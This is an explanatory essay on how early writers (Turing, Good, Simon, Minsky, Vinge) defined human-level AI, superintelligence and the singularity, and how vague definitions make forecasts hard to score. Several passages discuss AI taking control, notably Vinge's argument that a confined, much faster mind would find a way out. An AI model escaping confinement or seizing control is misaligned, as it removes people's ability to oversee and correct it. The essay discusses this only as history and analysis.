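# Early definitions of human-level AI, superhuman AI and the technological singularity

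## What a definition of human-level or superhuman AI has to settle

Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that matches people at intellectual work. Superhuman AI would surpass them. The technological singularity is a break in history that some writers expect technology to cause, most often through superhuman AI. Between 1950 and about 2005, a small, mixed group of writers predicted one or more of these events, often with a date. Few of them specified exactly what would have to happen for their predictions to come true, and those who did gave different criteria.

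Some of the earliest ideas came from mathematicians. Alan Turing proposed a conversational test of machine thinking in 1950, and I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. The first AI researchers, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, spoke mainly to fellow scientists and to managers who wondered how computers would affect their firms. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, reached a wider public. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the popular magazine *Omni* as his first publication on the singularity. His best-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), began as a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version.

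Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, debated the same prospects on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 in the 1990s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a journal article for futures researchers, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). These circles were narrow. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser traces about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection to the earliest AI scientists, the futurists around those 1990s lists, and people interviewed for a single series in 2011 and 2012.

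Newer terms for human-level AI have not settled where the threshold lies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is now the most common name for AI of roughly human breadth. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Surveys of experts tend to use HLMI, for human-level or high-level machine intelligence.

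### What the phrase leaves open

People differ widely at almost any task, so "as good as a person" means little without a comparison class, the group of people the machine is measured against. An IQ score, for example, gives only a person's standing relative to some larger group, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Writers on AI have picked very different groups. Bostrom's superintelligence has to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks a competent machine only against adults who already have the skill in question.

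Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Nearly all adults would score zero at translating Finnish into Portuguese, so a poor translation program would outperform almost all of humanity but rank last among working translators. A definition of superhuman AI must also say whether the machine has to outperform people individually or collectively. Bostrom compares it with individual brains. He does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. A machine could therefore be a superintelligence in his sense and still be worse at physics than the world's physicists collectively.

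A definition also has to settle which tasks the AI must be able to do. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce "everything a human can do, approximately", and most of the difficulty is in deciding what "approximately" allows. If a few diners insist on human waiters, AI cannot entirely replace waiters, but it would be silly to withhold the label for that reason. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, points out that if a machine's skills improve at different rates, the others will be far past human level by the time the last one reaches it, as arithmetic has been for a long time. The first machine to be human-level at everything would therefore look very superhuman overall. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a basis for theory, since there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no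 agreed way of combining abilities into one measure. For forecasting, though, a stipulated list of tasks is enough.

Definitions differ on whether the list of required abilities should include physical work. Morris and colleagues think that physical skill makes a system more general but do not require it. The "coffee test", by contrast, requires a robot to enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists this test among four possible definitions of AGI.

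A definition has to settle how much the AI can cost to run, which is easier to forget. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Someone worried about what such a machine might do has good reason to call it human-level, but an economist who studies wages can ignore it until it costs no more than a worker. Grace notes that the expensive machine could plausibly arrive years before the affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they haven't distinguished them. The definition must also settle whether speed counts. Burnell and colleagues keep speed separate from the ten mental faculties they propose to measure, since it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they would still record it because a system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Vinge called a mind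 that surpasses ours only by running faster "weak superhumanity".

A definition has to settle whether a laboratory demonstration is enough or whether the AI must be in wide use. Morris and colleagues accept a demonstration, because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable machine out of service. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", the definition that MIRI leaned towards, which at first required programs to actually perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He later required only that they be able to automate those jobs, in part because many present jobs will vanish anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

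Some authors also bring consciousness into the definition. Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake", while Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have experiences. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. That reason seems decisive for forecasting, since nobody could check whether conscious machines had arrived by a predicted date.

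Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, settles most of these matters in one definition. His HLMI is a machine that can do at least 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker in each, with at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. He treats the numbers as adjustable. Someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months' training and a cost no higher than a human's. Someone afraid of losing control of AI might require 90th-percentile performance in only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at any cost.

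### Five ways of defining a milestone

These choices concern what the machine can do and under what conditions. Authors have also differed over what kind of fact should show that the milestone has been reached.

One sort of definition is a test. For example, human-level AI might be said to exist when a program can pass a secondary school's final examinations in every subject, on papers it has never seen. Tests are quick to score, but a machine may pass one in a way nobody anticipated. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, though they added that some trick might work instead. Chess machines later beat the best players in the world, largely by brute-force search, but could do almost nothing else.

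Another option is to define human-level AI by the work it can do, such as keeping a bakery's books for a year without a bookkeeper. This comes closer to what most people care about, but it requires harder judgements about quality. AI Impacts imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price, and it is not obvious whether that AI has matched the hairdressers.

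A definition based on hardware might date human-level AI to the year when a thousand dollars buys a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain. Computer prices are easy to check, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, as Muehlhauser observes. A computer could also reach the chosen speed before anyone knows how to program it to match human intelligence.

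The remaining two sorts of definition measure changes in the world rather than the machine itself. A definition by rate of change might set the milestone at the first year in which world output doubles. A definition by consequence might set it at the day when no human committee can follow the reasoning behind the laws it passes. A real definition by consequence may exist in a contract. According to Keep the Future Human, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. But a firm could earn that sum from many narrow products, or fail to earn it with a brilliant machine that it marketed badly. Both sorts of definition are also useless as warnings, because nobody can apply them until the change has happened.

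An author may use several criteria at once. In his essay, Vinge starts from minds greater than ours, expects them to bring much faster progress, and describes the singularity as the point at which our models of the world fail.

### A machine that does nine desk tasks in ten

Suppose everyone agrees that a company's new machine beats most adults at 90% of the tasks an office worker does with a screen and a telephone, and fails at the other 10%. They also agree that it has no body and costs ten times the salary of the person whose work it does.

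| Definition | Is the machine human-level or better? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose everyday usage: better than the average adult at most office work | Yes | Neither price nor the failures count |
| "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues | Undecided | It must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks |
| HLMI with Muehlhauser's first settings | No | Bodily jobs make up far more than 5% of occupations; the price would be acceptable |
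| HLMI in the expert surveys that AI Impacts quotes | No | It must do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Coffee test | No | It has no body |
| Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it | No | It must far outdo the best brains in practically every field |
| Brain-equivalent computing for a thousand dollars | Undecided | The description omits the hardware |
| World output doubles in a year | Undecided | The description omits the economy |

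The verdict for Competent AGI is "undecided" because of the comparison class. Most adults cannot draft a lease, so a machine that beats most adults at this may still be worse than any lawyer. Muehlhauser's other settings also change the verdict. Under those for the job market, the machine fails because it is too expensive. Under those for loss of control, price is irrelevant and the machine must match a 90th-percentile AI researcher, but we have not been told whether it can.

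A machine that can do 90% of desk tasks may still be unable to do most desk jobs in full. If each job consists of twenty separate tasks and the machine's failures fall at random, it can do all twenty in only about 12% of jobs (0.9^20). If the failures all fall in a few specialised occupations, it can do nearly every other desk job from start to finish. The 90% figure is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the machine meets a definition that counts whole professions.

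Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim that real systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles or on efficiency in learning new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so another judge might sort some cases differently, but it is hard to dispute that the verdicts differ between definitions.

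### What happens to a date

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, and the desk-task machine goes on sale in 2029. The forecaster's friends point to the 90% and say the forecast was correct. Critics point to the remaining 10%, the price, or the missing hands. Both sides have their facts right, and studying the machine further could not settle the dispute. The forecast would be clearly wrong only if AI met no reasonable reading of "human-level" by 2030, and clearly right only if it met all of them. Many possible outcomes fall between the two, as an uneven machine likely would, and these can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who writes that "fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong."

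The remedy is a set of resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. They specify the comparison class, the tasks, the price and anything else that matters, and preferably also who will judge. *Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as an example of a term too ambiguous to use in a forecasting question without a definition. Even careful rules can stop working over a long period. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on reports from a media outlet that later closes. Precise criteria can also select an event that is easy to check, like a chess victory, but may turn out to matter little.

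Some researchers have declined to give dates for human-level AI. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* reports that when Pat Hayes, a former president of the main professional association for AI, was asked for one, he replied that he did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. MIRI's answer is that people often do useful work with imprecise concepts, and engineers did build self-driving cars without first agreeing on what one is. That is a fair defence of research, but a forecast still has to define the event it is dating.

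Loose wording also hides agreement. Suppose two forecasters both expect the desk-task machine in 2030, and expect its cost to halve every three years until it matches one salary in about 2040. Both also expect it to master the missing tenth of desk tasks by 2045, and robots to manage physical work by 2065. Asked when human-level AI will arrive, one answers 2030 and the other 2065. Their answers differ by thirty-five years only because they define the term differently. Two people who both answer 2040 might likewise be using different definitions and expect very different futures.

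Experts' forecasts also change with the wording of the question. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. The definitions cannot explain all of that gap, because a machine that does every task more cheaply than a worker could presumably also do every job.

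## The first definitions, 1950 to 1975

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to define "think". He wrote that if the word means whatever people ordinarily mean by it, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often with a machine in the man's place.

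By that standard, the machine has to deceive people as often as a man does. Turing's forecast later in the paper used a fixed pass mark instead. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The two standards can give different results. If men fool the interrogator in 45% of games, a machine that does so in 30% meets the second standard but not the first.

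This forecast was precise by the standards of what followed. Turing gave a rough date, the size of the computer, the length of the conversation and the error rate, but he did not specify how many games to play or whether an "average interrogator" could have practised. The feat he predicted is also modest. Five minutes of typing leaves time for perhaps a dozen questions, and a program could get through many of them with evasive answers. The machine would not have to hold down a job, learn a trade or move a hand. Turing also conceded that a machine might think so differently from us that it would play the game badly, so losing would not prove that it couldn't think. No program is generally credited with reaching his mark in open conversation by 2000, though language models have done so since.

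In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The obvious way to check this is an opinion poll.

Turing also expected machines to go well beyond imitation. In 1951 he said that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He did not say how long that would take.

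### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found modern computing and died in February 1957. Ulam (1958) gave one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957* to a conversation with his friend about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

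Ulam does not mention superhuman machines in that sentence. It closes a paragraph about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that people might turn to other things. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam wrote about von Neumann's interest in computers, automata and the nervous system, but he did not connect them with the singularity. Vinge, who later made the word famous, also thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

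It is hard to say what would count as this event, because Ulam gave no date or rate of change and described only an appearance of approaching something. A medieval farmer shown a modern city might reasonably conclude that human affairs as he knew them had already stopped.

In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood, rather than settling towards one value or climbing steadily to infinity. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Nobody can continue a function through an essential singularity. Ulam did not link the two remarks, and he may have used both terms loosely. Together, though, they suggest a point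 where forecasting from the past fails, rather than one where progress becomes very fast.

### Good's road to the ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gradually developed the idea of a superhuman machine. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior when it could do its own programming. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an explosion that would begin once people had a "good enough" machine and set it to designing a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

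Good described a route to this point in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. If engineers could match the lizard, they could probably match the baby at many times the expense, and then a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

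The explosion in this essay is in science. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before, and he expected medicine, for instance, to make giant strides every month. The threshold for starting this explosion is lower than the one he became known for, because the machine has to reach the level of a Newton or better but doesn't also have to surpass every poet and diplomat.

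Good's guess for all this was 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machines would not hit a ceiling, but he took the possibility seriously. If they did, they would be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages and writing music and poetry, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought the main hope for an explosion would then lie in specially bred men and women. In another note he considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, in the way that some businesses and countries are too large, though he preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer.

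Good's most quoted text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came three years later. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it defines such a machine by its ability to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be far better than the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels, and falling short in even one intellectual field would disqualify it. The definition does not cover physical work or cost.

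Good did discuss cost elsewhere in the paper. Vivian Bowden, a computing pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. Human-level AI therefore held little interest for him as a milestone, and he expected engineers to pass through it on the way to an ultraintelligent machine.

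### The intelligence explosion, step by step

Good's argument takes up two sentences, and it is easier to examine when written out:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

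The first three steps are close to being true by definition, because a machine that is better than us at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. The inference is therefore safe, but a critic who believes that machines will always be poor designers can accept all three steps and still deny that an ultraintelligent machine will ever exist.

Step 4 does not follow so easily. People designed the machine, and it designs better than they do, but this does not show that it can produce something better than itself, because Good compared it with individuals and people design computers in teams. A machine could be a better engineer than any member of a team of two thousand and still be unable, by itself, to improve on what the team had made. Running many copies of the machine might solve this problem. Good had part of this answer in 1962, when he pointed out that machines could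 communicate directly and act as a single machine, whereas human committees depend on speech, which is slow. The repair is reasonable but not a proof, since it assumes that people can afford enough copies and that the copies work well together.

The last step depends most on further assumptions. If each machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10% more capable, the newest machine is 2.6 times as capable as the original after ten generations and about 117 times as capable after fifty. If improvements get harder to find, so that the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become even 22% better than the original. If the gains stay at 10% but each generation takes half as long as the one before, starting at a year, any number of generations fits into two years, at least until the process reaches physical limits. Every machine designs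 a better one in all three cases, but how fast and how far capability grows differs greatly.

We can't determine from Good's definition which case to expect. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers adds the kind of premise it lacks, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the question as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and calls it an open problem.

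Each improvement may bring the next one sooner, because a more capable designer should work faster, and Good expected electronic components to operate about a million times as fast as neurons. But designing a machine also involves building prototypes and waiting for experiments, and faster thinking shortens these steps much less. An editor of the 1962 volume added a note to Good's essay saying that some problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. His example was psychical research, but the point also applies to the design of intelligent machines.

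The argument also assumes more than it needs to. A machine that was excellent at designing machines but hopeless at everything else could start the sequence, as Good's 1959 version allows. It is less clear that the sequence would then produce machines that surpass people at everything, because each machine might only be a better designer than the last. But a designer can be bad at a task and still build something that does it better. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gives the example of Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. The narrower version is the stronger argument because it assumes less. It also implies that an explosion could begin before any machine met Good's definition of ultraintelligence, so the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine would not be a reliable early warning.

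### Good's forecast and his condition

In the 1965 paper, Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make. This forecast gives a single probability for two events, although such a machine could be built without being the last necessary invention. Its deadline is also later and less precise than his guess of 1978. No such machine had appeared by 2000, which counts against the forecast but does not refute it, because Good gave odds only a little better than even.

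Good's claim about the last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition applies to whether people could stop inventing after the explosion, not to the explosion itself, which Good expected either way. It is a strange safeguard, because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage, but others drop it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for instance, ends the quotation just before the condition, which makes the claim appear unconditional.

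Good was unsure whether such machines would benefit humanity. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. In 1965 he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but noted that the value could be negative. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction".

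### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's eight

Herbert Simon made his best-known forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), published in the same year as Good's paper. He wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. This is a very broad definition based on work. "Any work" includes surgery, plumbing and running a company, so the forecast required capable robots as well as capable programs by 1985. Simon treated price as a separate matter. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, even if machines could technically do them, so full employment in 1985 would not have proved him wrong. The forecast failed because machines in 1985 could not do most kinds of work at any price.

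Simon's earlier forecasts were easier to check. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast can be checked against the record, but for the other two someone has to judge whether a theorem is important and count theories in psychology. His 1965 forecast about "any work" was far more ambitious, and would have been much harder to score if it had not failed so plainly.

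Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, explained why physical work was such an obstacle. He wrote that no human is an amateur at finding their way about or coordinating hand and eye, because everyone has practised these all their waking life. "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks", he wrote, and because he doesn't know it, he thinks they are simple. In the early 1970s a program called DENDRAL could outperform postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound, while a robot at Stanford could just about assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. A definition that includes everything an ordinary person can do therefore includes some of the hardest things to automate.

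In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This standard is much lower than Good's, and the examples make it fairly vivid, but they don't specify how well the machine must do any of these things, so a program that printed jokes from a list would count as able to tell a joke.

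According to the rest of the quotation, the machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. An explosion could therefore start from an average mind, whereas Good's machine surpassed the people who design computers before it took over their work. The average human being does not know how to design a computer, so the machine would need some further ability, perhaps speed or perfect memory, that is not identified in the quotation. Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, so the remark is only weak evidence of what he believed, though it is decent evidence of what readers of *Life* were told in 1970.

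### What other researchers expected

A survey from 1972 suggests that most early AI researchers were not absurdly optimistic, although people often cite Simon and Minsky to show that they were. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, estimated how long computing systems would take to reach human level. Almost none expected it in less than twenty years, and the answers were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty.

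Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives a median answer of fifty years, or 2022. She counts sixty-three respondents, presumably because a few of the sixty-seven skipped this question. Almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong when she wrote, which means that only about a quarter had chosen twenty years or less. In 1972, Simon's deadline was thirteen years away, and the one attributed to Minsky was at most six.

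The survey gives only a rough estimate. Grace counts only about five possible answers, with none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. The true median could be well short of fifty. The term "human level" was as vague here as elsewhere, so the respondents may not all have been predicting the same event. AI Impacts could not establish how the sixty-seven respondents were chosen, or whether Michie ran the poll himself.

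Even so, the survey is stronger evidence than the famous quotations. Grace notes that MIRI's collection of forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980, all of them public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. The fifty-year median is also further off than the thirty to forty years that almost all later surveys have found. But the survey can't show what researchers thought in 1957 or 1965, when Simon made his forecasts. By 1972 they had seen several more years of slow progress, and some of them may have been more hopeful earlier. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) is consistent with this, as it describes forecasts as fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early and somewhat optimistic ones.

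John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, held in 1972 that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, judged machines "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions of specific hypothetical products would appear. Such products are much easier to recognise than human-level intelligence.

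There is some reason to be careful with cautious statements too. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats that such machines might pose to humanity. Powell (2023), in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that their claim that it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. The survey's respondents may have felt similar pressures, though they had less to gain from answering a questionnaire than from making a public statement. They were not all complacent about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

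## Vinge's singularity, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge began thinking about superhuman machines partly because he found it difficult to write fiction about the future. In his *Omni* piece of January 1983, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted that we would "soon create intelligences greater than our own". Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this prospect already troubled a number of writers, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

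According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, gravity at the centre of a black hole in theory approaches infinity, and the equations stop giving "physically useful or meaningful results". Vinge's comparison draws on this failure of the equations. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. The comparison conveys how little we could know about what comes after the technological singularity, but it doesn't help anyone recognise when it has been reached. The 1983 passage gives no date beyond "soon", although the remark about stories implies less than a century.

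Vinge told *Locus* magazine in 2001 that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned that soon after a human-equivalent intelligence appeared, the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. From the start he attributed this unpredictability to superhuman minds, rather than to technological progress alone as von Neumann had.

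### Four routes and one trend

The 1993 essay compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Its "precise cause", according to Vinge, would be the creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He gave four ways this might happen:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
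- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that we could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first route passes through human-level AI, but Vinge, like Good, expected AI to go beyond that level. He had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to themselves, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. He barely argued for this step. The simplest argument would be that engineers could run the same machine on faster hardware, though he went on to explain that this produces only one kind of superhuman mind.

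He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on ourselves should be easier than first understanding what we are and then reproducing all of it in a machine. He suggested letting mixed teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing office networks that make a group more effective than its members. He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. He had hoped that IA would prove safer than AI, but one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister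 elite".

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but his four routes are not independent. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added a note that the fourth does too, indirectly. If each route had a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94% with independent routes, but only 50% if all four succeeded or failed together.

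Vinge based his date for the singularity "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, which had improved at an "amazingly steady" rate for decades. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, drops the word "largely", so the forecast there seems to depend on hardware alone.

### From "within thirty years" to 2005–2030

In the essay's abstract, Vinge predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years" and that the human era will end shortly after. He cites a private communication from Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Repeating such a claim later postpones its deadline, which would be 1993 for a claim made in 1963 and 2023 for Vinge's.

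Vinge therefore wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened "before 2005 or after 2030". These are calendar dates, so they don't shift when the prediction is quoted later. They also add an early limit, so a superhuman machine in 1999 would have counted against him. The 2030 deadline is seven years later than the abstract's deadline of 2023. It is also a deadline for creating superhuman intelligence, whereas the abstract's deadline is only for having the means to create it, and people might have the means for years without using them.

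The range is still hard to score because a forecaster might be "surprised" by an event with a 5% chance or one with a 25% chance.

Vinge's range is also somewhat at odds with the rest of the essay. He reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the first gap would close in about fifteen years, in 2007, and the second in about fifty, in 2042. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after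 hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. For his date of 2030 to hold, either the hardware would have to match the brain well before the end of Moravec's range, or intelligence amplification (IA) would have to produce superhuman intelligence first.

In notes written in 2003 for a reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge still found his date range reasonable, and Vinge (2010) kept it in a talk to AI researchers. By then he was calling the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. That could be true even if the singularity would probably not happen, for example if catastrophe had a 60% chance, the singularity 25% and all other futures together 15%.

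### A fast mind and a better mind

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind during an argument about confinement. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over several years. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be just over five minutes for the masters.

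The prisoner has only weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind run faster. Strong superhumanity "would be more than cranking up the clock speed", though Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight, implying that it would not. He allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better, so the difference lies in how a mind is organised.

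The dog example shows that speed does not improve every kind of mind. It is weaker evidence about people, who can write down what they learn and build on it later. Humanity gained a great deal of insight in the thousand years before 1993, although this took the work of a great many people.

We would need different evidence to recognise the two kinds of mind. Suppose a machine designs a bridge in a minute, and a team of experienced engineers takes a year to design one to the same specification. The designs are equally good, and the engineers can follow every step of the machine's work. If the machine does as well in every other kind of intellectual work, it is weakly superhuman, and timing its work is enough to show this. Speed at one task would not be enough, since even a pocket calculator is faster than people at arithmetic.

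To be strongly superhuman, the machine must produce designs that the engineers would never reach, however long they worked. No experiment could prove this directly, because a team that fails for ten years might succeed in the eleventh. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as the engineers' failure to follow the machine's explanations after years of study. They could still confirm that the bridge stood up, since people can often check an answer they couldn't have found.

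A weakly superhuman mind might also look strongly superhuman at first. If it had spent a thousand subjective years thinking about bridges, its designs would baffle everyone until human engineers caught up. The first superhuman machine might therefore be impossible to classify as weak or strong when it appeared.

Vinge's claim about prediction depends on strong superhumanity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". A fast human mind might produce in a week what would otherwise take people a few centuries. This would be a shock, but the results would be the kind of thing that people make, and we could guess at some of them.

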